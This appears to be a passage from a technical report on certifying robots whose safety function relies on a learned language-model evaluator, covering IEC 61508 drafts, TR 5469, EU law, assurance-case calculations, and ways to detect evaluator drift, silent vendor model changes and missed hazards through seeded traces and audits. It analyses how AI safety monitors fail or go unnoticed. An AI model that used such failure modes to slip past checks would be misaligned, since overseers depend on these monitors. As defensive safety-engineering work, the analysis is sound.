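If nobody is available, the robot has to stop, which can itself be hazardous. A wheeled robot that loses power stays where it is, but a two-legged robot falls over, as EHS Today points out, and may weigh up to 150 pounds (68 kilograms). Its safe state might be a controlled crouch, which requires power, working joints and balancing software. These all become part of the safety function, and their failures count against its failure allowance. Standards for humanoid robots are still at an early stage.

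Stopping at the wrong moment can also be unsafe for robots that don't need to balance. When a contract condition fails, SafeGate's monitor halts the robot and blocks every later action, so a robot that has already turned on a stove can't turn it off. RoboSafe suits this case better because it can insert a step that switches off the stove. The designer has to define a safe state for each phase of a task and check that the robot can still reach it after a "hazardous" or "unsure" verdict.

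### Whether a learned model should earn any credit

The EHS Today article argues that a learned evaluator should get no safety credit. Nobody fully understands how an AI-based safety system will behave in every situation, so it has no true fail-safe. The article calls for a separate safety layer that follows verifiable logic and monitors distance, speed and sensor thresholds, regardless of the AI's output. This is convincing for collisions, because conventional equipment prevents them faster and with far better evidence that it works.

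The argument is weaker for the article's example of the bear repellent, which no distance sensor would have recognised. The article's remedy is a risk assessment of each site before installation, which can work in a warehouse with a known list of goods. In a laboratory where people fill buckets every day, an assessment can identify the general hazard, but the robot still won't know which bucket holds acid at a given time.

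Huang and colleagues, by contrast, put learned perception inside the safety function. They call traditional sensors "semantically blind" because they can't distinguish a certified operator from an intruder. In their prototype, two matching computers detect people and control the robot in parallel, so that one can continue if the other fails. A language model helps turn the standard's text into the distance rule at the design stage but has no part in runtime decisions. They present the design as a practical path toward PL d under ISO 13849, with a structure that tolerates any single fault.

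The second computer protects against a crash or a dead processor. But if both computers run the same detector, they will miss the same person in the same unusual posture. The design therefore handles random hardware failures well but doesn't address the detector's systematic misses, which are the subject of the dispute.

Kim and colleagues take a position between the two, pairing learned monitors with a separate gate for physical limits. They reject relying only on safety trained into the controller, because nothing outside the model would then stop an unsafe action.

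Only a learned model can recognise some hazards. If a laboratory gives the evaluator no credit for reducing the risk from these hazards, then to be consistent it must also remove them or keep the robot away from them. Otherwise people still depend on the evaluator, but there is no target for it to meet. Capped credit seems better, if the team has measured the evaluator's miss rate for each hazard type on the cases that the other safeguards let through. The evaluator should get no credit for hazard types on which nobody has tested it.

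The strongest objection to giving the evaluator any credit is that a change in the robot's work could raise the miss rate to nearly 100% without anyone noticing. Capping the credit limits the damage. In the design with the acid-free descaler and the tag reader, losing the evaluator completely would raise the frequency of hazardous pours from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is the SIL 1 limit. If the designer had relied on the evaluator for the whole factor of 20,000, losing it would allow a hazardous pour every 50 hours.

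## Getting the evaluator assessed under standards and law

A team that wants credit for the risk its evaluator reduces, even by a factor of ten, has to convince an assessor, who works from published standards. As of late 2026, no standard sets requirements for a trained model inside a safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) reports only guidelines and a draft standard. The team can apply existing standards to the conventional parts of the robot, but has to build its own argument for the evaluator.

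The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The final vote on the software part of the third edition, IEC 61508-3, closed on 13 November 2026, but a standards catalogue still lists that part as in development. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association says it expects the new edition in early 2027. Drafts from 2025 show roughly what it will contain, though each carries a warning not to use it for reference.

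### Whether a neural network can comply with IEC 61508-3

According to the IEC draft of the software part, the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be quantified. A developer may still claim the target failure rate for a safety function after meeting every requirement in the standard. Conventional software gets its SIL this way, and a neural network can do so only if it can meet the same requirements.

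In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Peter Ladkin (2025), a safety consultant, doubts that it can. He told a mailing list of safety engineers that nobody he knew working on the third edition saw any way for a deep neural network to meet the software part. This is one engineer's report about his colleagues, but the draft is consistent with it. According to its list of changes, all requirements on the use of AI are limited to references to external guidance.

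Ladkin gives the same answer for conventional code written by a language model. The software part has more than 50 documentation requirements, and he says no human assessor would believe a model's assurance that it had met them. This matters when the laboratory team writes the program that assembles the traces or reads the container tags, because these are the parts of the design that can comply.

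IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) similarly concludes that the methods used to build AI differ so much from those safety standards recommend that developers need "alternative safety arguments". In Britain, if no suitable standard exists, a company can argue from first principles that its system is safe. IET recommends caution where the consequences could be severe, and warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

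### Levels of use and classes of technology

The most widely cited guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it contains advice and no requirements. It classifies an AI system by how a safety function uses it and by how well existing safety methods apply to it. There are six levels of use:

| Level | Use of AI | Example from the laboratory |
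|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automated decisions | Evaluator that allows or blocks a pour |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | Model that warns technicians about a dirty camera |
| B1, B2 | Only in developing the safety system | Test grader |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Robot controller, which affects the demand rate |
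| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Evaluator that can add stops but can't cancel the scanner's |

The same evaluator can have different levels for different hazards. It is at level D for collisions, because the scanner stops the arm without the evaluator, and at level A1 for a pour from an untagged container, because nothing else can act in time.

Flehmig and colleagues worked out a level D example for refuelling ships with hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, two AI models estimate the leakage rate and forecast how the gas will spread, so operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves if the measured concentration reaches the flammability limit. A bad forecast may cause needless action, but it can't block the shutdown. The design needs no safety credit for the models, and existing standards cover the shutdown. The laboratory can't copy this design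 for pouring, because a gas detector responds only after the chlorine has formed.

The other classification has three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology entirely with existing safety methods, class II only partly, and class III not at all. A small decision tree that an engineer can check by hand might be class I. A trained evaluator is class II at best, and only if the team can find other methods, such as statistical testing, to cover what the existing ones don't. A language model from a supplier that discloses neither its training data nor its updates looks more like class III.

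The evaluator's class may determine whether the third edition of IEC 61508 covers it. The IEC draft of Part 1, the general requirements, covers class I, and class II in combination with TS 22440, a specification that ISO and IEC are still writing. It doesn't list class III as covered. The draft software part, however, lists all three classes in its scope after the words "does apply". The final text needs to resolve this conflict, and a team with a class III evaluator shouldn't rely on the software part's broader scope.

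A note in the draft of Part 1 allows the SIL concept to be applied to hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore truthfully sell a computer as SIL 2 even if the evaluator running on it misses half of all hazards. The draft also does not assign a final SIL to part of a safety function, so advertising a product as a "SIL 1 evaluator" would misuse the term.

KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardization, criticises the scheme for ignoring the actual risk of the whole system. An evaluator that prevents chlorine leaks and one that prevents coffee spills are both at level A1. This is a limitation if somebody uses the scheme alone, but it matters less if they also do a risk assessment, which would give the two functions different SILs.

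### What TS 22440 is meant to add

Ladkin says many of his colleagues are working on TS 22440 because neural networks can't meet the software part of IEC 61508. TS 22440 will describe in much more detail than TR 5469 how developers may use "encapsulated" networks in systems that would normally fall under IEC 61508. This approach is based on accepting the criticism and offers a separate set of requirements.

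The specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, has the same title as the report. The comment period for the committee draft of the specification's third part, on examples, closed on 11 April 2026. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part sets requirements for AI within a safety function, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI that helps design, develop or verify safety functions. The last group would include test graders. Developers must use the specification together with a functional safety standard.

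In a talk reported by ZDNet Korea in February 2026, Riccardo Mariani, a vice-president at Nvidia who takes part in the standards work, said that the requirements will depend on the model's complexity and the level of use. A large model at level A1 will therefore probably face the strictest requirements. Mariani's earlier slides, *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (2023), list questions that developers of a neural network have to answer, including what counts as a correct output, what range of inputs they evaluate and how they know that verification is complete. For the laboratory's evaluator, the team answers the first by defining a hazardous pour, the second with its operating profile and the third with the number of traces fixed before the test.

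Encapsulation presumably means surrounding the network with conventional parts. Flehmig and colleagues summarise the three architectures that TR 5469 suggests: a backup without AI, a supervisor that restricts the model's actions, and several models whose outputs are combined by voting. They add a guard that checks the inputs and a monitor for unusual ones. The laboratory robot already has a backup action, which is to hold the bottle upright, and the tag reader serves as a supervisor.

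These parts do little about a confident mistake in an ordinary-looking scene. Encapsulation can limit how many hazardous pours depend on the evaluator, but the miss rate for those pours still has to be measured in tests.

### Robot standards and UL's documents

The robot standards cover much of the machine around the evaluator. ISO 13849-1 applies to the scanner, the safety controller and the stop, although its software section has no specific requirements for AI. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part for industrial robots and another for the complete applications built with them. According to Failure-First, ISO 10218 and ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, cover hardware measures such as emergency stops, force limits and protective zones, but not the AI's decisions. An assessor can use such standards to check whether the arm stops on command, but not whether the evaluator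 recognises bleach.

Robots that fall over without power will get a separate standard, ISO 25785-1. It will cover two-legged and four-legged robots and others that have to balance. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body, said that the project officially began in May 2025, involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries and aims to publish in about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea. The standard won't apply to the laboratory robot, which has a stable wheeled base. But a developer who puts the same evaluator on a humanoid robot has no finished standard for safe stopping to follow.

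UL Solutions' *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* describes two documents that address AI directly. UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products, including those that use machine learning. Developers use it to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is safe enough for its intended use. It doesn't set a maximum miss rate, so the developer must propose and defend one. UL 3115 covers the safety and governance of AI-based products in general. It is an "outline of investigation", which UL can certify products against before a consensus standard exists.

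UL Solutions sells assessments against both UL 3115 and UL 4600, so its description of them is partly advertising. The company also names SIL 2 and PL d as typical expectations for collaborative robots and industrial automation, but a UL 3115 certificate would not show that an evaluator meets either. For the laboratory robot, UL 4600 is more useful than UL 3115 because it gives the team a format for an argument that no other standard prescribes.

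### Qualifying a test grader as a tool

A test grader performs no safety function, but developers may rely on its results when they design one, for example to estimate the demand rate. Functional safety standards call such software a support tool, and the IEC draft of the software part explicitly includes testing tools in this category.

The edition in force divides off-line support tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the executable program. T2 tools help with testing or verification, so they can fail to reveal a fault but can't create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the program. For T2 and T3 tools, the developer must assess how much depends on the tool and how it might fail, and deal with those failures. For T3 tools, the developer also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification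 or documentation.

A grader that only scores finished runs fits T2. If the developer also trains the controller on those scores, T3 is more appropriate, because the grader's mistakes then affect the controller's behavior.

The car standard ISO 26262 classifies each use of a tool by whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to reveal one, and by how likely someone is to prevent or notice the malfunction. If a malfunction could have either effect and nobody is likely to prevent or notice it, the tool needs the highest of three confidence levels and the strictest qualification. If someone almost certainly would, the tool needs no qualification.

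In the earlier example, staff reviewed all 288 runs that the grader flagged but none of the 9,712 "safe" runs, so they would notice a false alarm but not the ten misses among the "safe" runs. The grader therefore needs the highest confidence level for its misses, even though its false alarms are harmless.

Better checking could lower that level. If staff reviewed a random sample of about 2,500 of the 9,712 "safe" runs, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. A program that reads the simulator's true state could check all 9,712 runs, but only for hazards it was written to detect. The IEC's draft definitions distinguish direct verification of a tool's output, which uses no other software tool, from indirect verification, which may depend on one. A chemist's review of a run verifies the grader's output directly, while a second language model's review is indirect and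 may miss the same hazards as the grader.

ISO 26262 also allows a developer to qualify a tool through experience with it, and the draft third edition of IEC 61508 has a section on usage history in its new annex on support tools. Relying on past use suits a compiler, whose users tend to notice crashes and wrong results. A grader's history can look perfect because nobody reviewed its "safe" verdicts. The developer should instead validate the grader on labelled traces and measure a separate miss rate for each hazard type.

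### Frozen models under EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a third-party assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The same requirement applies when a manufacturer builds such a system into a machine instead of selling it separately. The manufacturer has to involve a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to carry out these assessments.

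It is unclear whether this covers an evaluator that stops learning before it is sold. "Self-evolving" ordinarily describes behaviour that changes by itself, and a frozen evaluator's behaviour doesn't. The legislators could also have written "machine learning" alone if they had wanted to include every trained model. On this reading, the category would include an evaluator that adds rules to its memory during use, as RoboSafe does, but not the same evaluator with its memory locked.

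The opposite reading is based on the rule's purpose. The regulation's preamble justifies outside assessment by characteristics such as data dependency and opacity, which a frozen model also has. Its behaviour also came from training instead of a programmer's instructions, which could count as a form of self-evolution. It would be odd to require a notified body for a small model that adjusts one parameter in use, but not for a large frozen model whose errors nobody can predict.

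The narrow reading fits the regulation's wording better, but relying on it is a considerable risk for a manufacturer. If an authority later disagrees, the manufacturer will have sold the robot without a required assessment. The laboratory robot's manufacturer should ask a notified body early and plan for an assessment if the answer is unclear. Even under the narrow reading, the manufacturer must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements and may need a third-party assessment for other reasons.

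The argument for keeping an evaluator outside the category is stronger when the evaluator has no safety credit, because it then doesn't ensure a safety function. For collisions, the manufacturer can show that the scanner provides all the required protection. For pouring, the argument fails if the risk assessment depends on the evaluator, regardless of how the manual describes it.

The answer can also affect the manufacturer's duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act treats an AI safety component as high-risk if the product falls under one of the listed product laws and needs a third-party assessment under that law. If a frozen evaluator doesn't need that assessment under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer may therefore avoid the high-risk duties too. These duties include risk management, data governance, human oversight, and testing the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds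 that the provider sets in advance.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. During the negotiations, some legislators wanted to regulate AI in machinery through machinery law alone, so a manufacturer should check the final text to see which of the AI Act's duties still apply directly to machinery.

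The EU AI Act doesn't specify how low a miss rate has to be. A manufacturer that complied with harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way of meeting its laws, would be presumed to conform to the Act. Failure-First noted in 2026 that the European standards bodies were still developing these standards.

### Why 85% accuracy is not a safety target

Failure-First has proposed minimum scores for automated safety evaluators. An evaluator used for regulatory purposes would need an accuracy of at least 85% and a kappa of at least 0.60 on at least 100 human-labelled traces. The minimums would be 70%, 0.40 and 50 traces for published benchmarks, and 50%, 0.20 and 30 traces for internal research. The proposal is self-published, and no standards body has adopted it or the project's related standard, F1-STD-001.

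Failure-First chose a threshold of 85% partly because none of its own evaluators reaches it, to show that small models are not yet reliable enough for regulatory use without human oversight. The warning is sensible, but it doesn't connect the threshold to any tolerable risk.

Kappa measures how often an evaluator agrees with human labels beyond what chance would produce. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance,

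kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Suppose two evaluators each judge 100 traces, of which 20 are hazardous:

| | Hazardous traces missed | Safe traces stopped | Accuracy | Kappa | Meets the regulatory thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 10 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 90% | 0.62 | Yes |
| Second evaluator | 0 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 84% | 0.62 | No |

The first evaluator passes despite missing half of all hazards, while the second catches every hazard in the test but fails because of its false alarms. Accuracy and kappa count a miss and a false alarm as one error each, although a miss can lead to toxic gas and a false alarm would only be a nuisance in the laboratory.

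Failure-First's protocol calls for results by category and the direction of errors, so a careful reader of the full report would see that the first evaluator misses half the hazards. But the proposal sets no maximum for the miss rate. A sample of 100 traces is also small. If 20 are hazardous and the evaluator misses none, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

Suppose an evaluator with 85% accuracy is equally good at both kinds of trace, so it misses 15% of hazards. Its risk reduction factor is 1/0.15, or 6.7. SIL 1 on demand, the lowest level, requires more than 10, so the evaluator would not reach it or earn the capped credit of ten. On the laboratory robot, with a demand every 50 hours, it would let a hazardous pour through about every 330 hours, a rate 300 times the hourly limit for SIL 1.

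Two of the other proposals are more useful because they would make an assessor's work easier. The first is that, for regulatory use, the evaluator should come from a different vendor than the model it evaluates, unless the developer measures and corrects for the evaluator's bias towards its own vendor's models. The second is that the people who label the traces should have no commercial ties to any model vendor involved. Models from different vendors can still share errors, however.

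Failure-First says that no standards body has adopted F1-STD-001, so its argument that companies can cite the standard as evidence of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" under the AI Act seems optimistic. A company can borrow test ideas from the standard, but needs another justification for its error limits.

### An assurance case for the laboratory robot

An assurance case states a claim about a system, the conditions under which the claim holds and the evidence for it. The case below covers only the release of toxic gas when the robot pours one liquid into another. It uses the design with an acid-free descaler, machine-readable tags on containers and an evaluator credited with a factor of ten. The numbers are illustrative.

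The team wants to claim fewer than 10⁻⁶ hazardous pours an hour, the limit for SIL 2. A tag reader that blocks 99% of hazardous pours would put the design exactly at this limit, with no margin for hardware faults or late stops. The team therefore improves the reader until it blocks 99.5%.

| Part of the argument | Hazardous pours per hour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The controller proposes them | 10⁻³ | Audit of scenes and tests of the controller |
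| The tag reader lets 0.5% through | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 598 hazardous pours blocked without a failure |
| The evaluator lets 10% of those through | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 29 hazardous pours of each type caught without a miss |
| Hardware faults and late stops add to this | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | Component failure rates and timing tests |
| Total | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | |

The claim holds for one laboratory, one list of chemicals and fixed versions of the controller, the evaluator and its prompt. The robot has to stop with the bottle upright before every pour and wait for a "safe" verdict. If the verdict is missing or "unsure", the robot keeps waiting until a person identifies the contents. If any of these conditions changes, the claim lapses until the team rechecks it.

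The team tests the evaluator on pours that the tag reader has let through, setting up a separate scene for each pour. The tests cover three hazards: untagged containers, residues in containers that look empty, and tagged containers refilled with a different liquid.

Suppose the evaluator catches all 29 pours of the first two types but misses most of the third, in which a refilled container carries a valid tag for the wrong liquid and the trace may contain no sign of the change. The calculation then gives the evaluator no credit for the third type and counts every such pour as missed. If refilled containers account for a tenth of the pours that reach the evaluator, its overall miss rate is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 10%, or 19%. The total rises to 1.35 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is above the SIL 2 limit.

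The demand rate is even less certain. A figure of 10⁻³ an hour assumes that the new descaler has left only 1 hazardous scene in 10,000. An audit that found no hazards in 5,000 scenes would support an upper bound of 6 in 10,000, six times as many. Together, the two problems could bring the total to 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour.

Statistical confidence is a smaller concern. The team has 95% confidence in each of three bounds, for the hazardous scenes, the tag reader and the evaluator, which guarantees only 85% confidence that all three hold. Raising this to 95% would take a little over a third more test cases for each bound. The evaluator gets no credit for reducing the risk from hazards that nobody has listed.

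An assessor could reasonably accept three claims on this evidence. The tag reader, safety controller and brakes can be given a SIL or performance level in the usual way, because they are conventional equipment whose software the team can develop under existing standards. The evaluator can be credited with a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for untagged containers and residues, but with no SIL and no credit for refilled containers. The whole arrangement can then be rated at fewer than 10⁻⁵ hazardous pours an hour, the limit for SIL 1, even if both doubts are justified.

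The robot needs SIL 2 under the risk assessment, so it isn't ready to pour in the open laboratory. The team could reach SIL 2 by auditing about 30,000 scenes, or 1,500 hours of the robot's work, without finding a hazard, and by putting seals on tagged containers so that a refilled one is easy to recognise. A quicker alternative is to let the robot pour only under a working fume hood and repeat the risk assessment for that arrangement. If the required level falls to SIL 1, the existing evidence would be enough.

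## Keeping the claim valid in operation

Suppose the assessor has approved the laboratory robot at SIL 1 for pouring under a fume hood. The robot's assurance case lapses when any of its conditions changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety methods, warns that this can happen without any obvious failure. The robot keeps pouring and the evaluator keeps returning verdicts, but the evidence no longer applies to them. After approval, the team therefore has to watch for changes, repeat the tests each change affects, and know when to stop relying on the evaluator.

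### What to freeze and what to retest

The team has to keep the evaluator's version, prompt and settings on the robot as it froze them for the test, and keep the camera positions, the tag reader and the program that assembles the traces unchanged too. If the team runs the model on its own computers, it can record a checksum of the model file and check the file against it every day, but when a vendor hosts the model, the team usually has only a version name to check.

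A version name doesn't guarantee that the model behind it stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and compared the probabilities the model gave for the start of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. None of the providers they asked confirmed a change, though one said it makes changes regularly. The check costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway returned these probabilities. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that needs only the text of the replies. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting that a provider had used a different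 model for 10% of requests.

A hosted model can also get worse by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, rising to 16% in the worst hour. The company's evaluations did not capture the degradation users were reporting. If an evaluator missed every hazard in the misrouted 0.8%, its miss rate would rise by 0.8 percentage points, which is 16 times the SIL 1 limit for an evaluator working alone.

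The table lists the main changes that void the claim until the team has retested the affected parts.

| Change | Why the old evidence no longer applies | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated controller | It proposes different hazardous actions, at a different rate | Demand rate and evaluator's miss rate for each hazard type |
| New site or new chemicals | The mix of hazards changes and new types may appear | Audit of scenes, tag reader's list, evaluator on each new type |
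| New or moved camera | The controller and the evaluator receive different images | Controller's unsafe-action rate, evaluator on physical scenes |
| Vendor update, new prompt or new threshold | The evaluator passes a different set of traces | Miss rate, false-alarm rate and response time |
| New tag reader | Different pours reach the evaluator | Tag reader, then evaluator on the pours it lets through |

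*When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) reports that a 60-degree change in camera viewpoint reduced a robot controller's success rate from 97% to 57%. A failed task isn't necessarily hazardous, but a controller that fails this much more often may also act unsafely at a different rate, so moving the camera can affect the demand rate as well as the miss rate.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends first analysing the impact of each change to a system, then running targeted tests for minor changes and re-evaluating the system for changes to its core behaviour or its exposure to hazards. Because the assessor capped the evaluator's credit at a factor of ten, retesting its miss rate takes only 29 hazardous traces for each credited hazard type.

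A vendor's update can make a judge stricter, more lenient or useless. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared successive versions of three open-weight models as judges of research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific justification for each, so an engineer who read only the justifications could easily have missed the problem.

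Zhang and Yang propose about 200 test calls before switching versions. If the scores have all shifted in the same direction, the team recalibrates them. If the cases rank in a different order, the team has to score the old cases again. If the scores no longer separate good cases from bad ones, the team should not use the new version. This is a useful first check for a robot evaluator, but it can't replace the miss-rate test, because even 200 hazardous traces without a miss would support only the claim that the miss rate is below 1.5%.

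### Auditing "safe" verdicts

People can routinely check a random sample of the traces that the evaluator judged safe. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a similar audit of a model that checks recommendation texts. People label about 300 texts a week, drawn from each of the model's possible decisions and weighted towards newer products. An audit of this size works if errors are fairly common.

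In the original design, 1 task in 1,000 on the laboratory robot brings a hazardous action. If the evaluator misses 1% of these actions, 1 trace in 100,000 contains a miss. A team that audits 1,000 traces a week, which is everything one robot does in 50 hours, would find a miss about every two years. With 300 traces a week, it would find one about every six years.

An audit that finds no misses is also weak evidence of a low miss rate. After a year and 52,000 traces, auditors could conclude only that the rate is below about 5.8%, even if they had overlooked nothing. The audit is better at detecting a large rise in the miss rate. If the evaluator began to miss half of all hazards, auditors would find a miss about every two weeks and would have a 95% chance of finding one within six weeks.

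The approved design loses even this ability, because with the acid-free descaler and the tag reader in place, only about one task in four million presents the evaluator with a hazardous pour. Auditors reviewing 1,000 traces a week would wait 77 years on average to see one, even if the evaluator missed them all.

Random audits are more useful for tracking hazards in the workplace. In the original laboratory, 1 scene in 500 contains a hazard, whether or not the controller acts on it, so a year's audit includes about 100 such scenes. That is enough to estimate the share of hazardous scenes to within about 20%, and the auditors may also find hazards that nobody has listed.

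### Seeded traces

Engineers face the same problem with conventional safety functions that rarely have to act. They solve it with a periodic proof test, in which a technician creates a demand, for example by tripping a sensor, and checks that the machine stops. A team can test an evaluator in a similar way by inserting seeded traces, which contain known hazards, into its ordinary work. Because the team knows how many hazards it inserted, it can calculate a miss rate. If the evaluator catches 299 out of 299, its miss rate is below 1% at 95% confidence, but only for the seeded hazard types.

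The team can insert a stored trace by software or set up a physical scene, such as coloured water in an untagged container. Software seeding takes less work, but it bypasses the cameras and the task log. Either way, a separate interlock has to block the pour if the evaluator approves it, and the evaluator must not have access to the mark the interlock uses to recognise the seed.

A frozen evaluator will usually repeat its earlier verdict on the same trace, so rerunning the same 299 traces every month adds almost nothing to the estimate of the miss rate. But a miss on a trace the evaluator has always caught suggests that something has changed. A team therefore needs a fixed set of seeds to detect changes and fresh seeds to estimate the miss rate.

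The proof-test formula gives a rough idea of how often to run the fixed set. If we pessimistically assume that every suspected change in Chauvin and colleagues' study would have disabled the evaluator completely, it would fail 0.86 times a year. Each failure would last half a test interval on average, so the evaluator would be disabled 0.8% of the time with weekly tests and 3.6% with monthly tests. To keep this share within the 0.05% that SIL 1 allows an evaluator working alone, the team would have to test every ten hours.

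Some failures escape a proof test. Brissaud and Oliveira's model includes failures that only a real demand reveals, and one of their parameter sets assumes that the proof test finds only 70% of hidden failures. For an evaluator, the corresponding failures are misses on hazard types that the team hasn't seeded. If the seeds cover the types that make up 90% of hazardous pours, catching all 299 seeds bounds the overall miss rate at 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%, because the evaluator might miss all of the remaining 10%.

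Seeds can also give misleading results for the types they do cover. Many airports project stored images of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of baggage to measure how well security officers detect them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some of these images look artificial, which could undermine the method. A robot evaluator might similarly react to a pasted edge or an odd timestamp instead of the acid. The team can check for this by making harmless seeds in the same way, such as a pasted-in container of water. If the evaluator stops those too, its success on the hazardous seeds is little evidence that it recognizes the hazard.

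Seeds that are too easy make the measured miss rate too low. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library that represents the items officers have to find, and takes account of viewpoint, overlapping objects and bag complexity. For the robot, the library should include partly hidden containers, labels that face away from the camera and task logs with gaps. If every label in the 299 seeds faces the camera, the result doesn't apply to labels that face away.

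Seeds become outdated when the robot's work changes. Traces from an old controller may describe a pour in words that the new one never uses. Outdated seeds, and seeds that the developers or a vendor have used for training, can stay in the fixed set but no longer count towards the miss rate.

Seeding can also lead the staff who respond to stops to treat them all as tests, because real hazards are so rare in the approved design that nearly every correct stop will be caused by a seed. The software should therefore reveal that a stop was seeded only after someone has checked the container.

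### What drift monitoring can detect

Between tests, software can monitor the evaluator continuously without labels. It can compare new traces with earlier ones, track the share of "hazardous" verdicts, and run a second evaluator in the background to count disagreements.

A fixed judge may agree less with people as its cases change, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift". Changes in the inputs, such as a new kind of container, give an early warning of this drift. But the evaluator may still judge an unfamiliar trace correctly. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested a method that predicts robot failures from how far the data lie from the training examples. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes, fell from 67.0% on familiar tasks to 51.3% on new ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

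The threshold for investigating a change in the share of each verdict must suit rare hazards. Failure-First proposes an investigation when any verdict's share shifts by more than 15 percentage points from a baseline of 100 traces. With a 2% false-alarm rate and 1 hazardous task in 1,000, the evaluator flags about 2.1% of tasks. If it began to call everything safe, that share would fall by only 2.1 points, which would not trigger an investigation. At 1,000 tasks a week, the evaluator would normally raise about 21 flags, so a better rule would respond to a week without any. But if the evaluator stopped recognising hazards and continued to raise false alarms, the weekly number would fall only from 21 to 20, too small a drop to distinguish from chance.

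Disagreement between evaluators can show that one of them has changed. Failure-First suggests a full calibration review if their agreement beyond chance (kappa) falls below 0.40. But if both evaluators miss a hazard, they agree that the trace is safe. None of the three signals shows which traces judged safe were actually hazardous, so a team can't calculate a miss rate from them.

Frequent checking also creates false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that repeating an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level after every new result raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses a monitor that starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new result against the assumption that nothing has changed. If the assumption is true, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however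 often the team checks.

Li applies this method to a fixed set of human-labelled cases, which the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The cases and labels never change, so only a change in the judge can shift the results. In a test with a real change of model version, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. If stops suddenly double, the laboratory team could use it to find out whether the controller is proposing more hazards or the evaluator has become stricter. Steady results on the fixed cases don't show that the miss rate is steady, though, because those cases don't include the new hazards the robot meets.

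### Near misses and fleet hours

Staff reports provide evidence about real hazards. For example, a technician might remove the grey bucket just before the robot pours into it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends also recording unexpected stops, repeated retries, human corrections and tasks that succeeded in an unsafe way.

Or counts an authorised action as a silent failure if the evidence was insufficient, even if the action was safe. By that definition, approving a pour into an unlabelled bucket is a failure even if the bucket turns out to hold water. Such cases are probably much more common than ones that produce toxic gas, so they can reveal a weakness earlier. To investigate them, the team needs a log of the full trace, the verdict and score, the software versions, what the robot did and who intervened. The team can also use the full trace to test the next version of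 the evaluator on the same case.

The team can't calculate a miss rate from reports because nobody knows how many hazards went unreported. A month with ten reports may have had more misses than usual, or just a more observant technician. Each confirmed miss still gives the team difficult seeds and may reveal a hazard type missing from its list.

Fleet operation provides the hours of exposure needed to bound the rate of dangerous failures. If a fleet works for H hours without a dangerous failure and the failure rate is constant, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/H, by the rule of three. Three million failure-free hours therefore support a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the SIL 2 limit, and 300,000 support the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵. One robot working 2,000 hours a year would take 1,500 years to accumulate three million hours, but a thousand such robots would take 18 months.

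The calculation is valid only if nothing relevant changed during those 18 months. At 0.86 changes a year, a hosted model has about a 28% chance of staying the same for that long. The team can count the hours before a change only if it can justify believing that the change did no harm.

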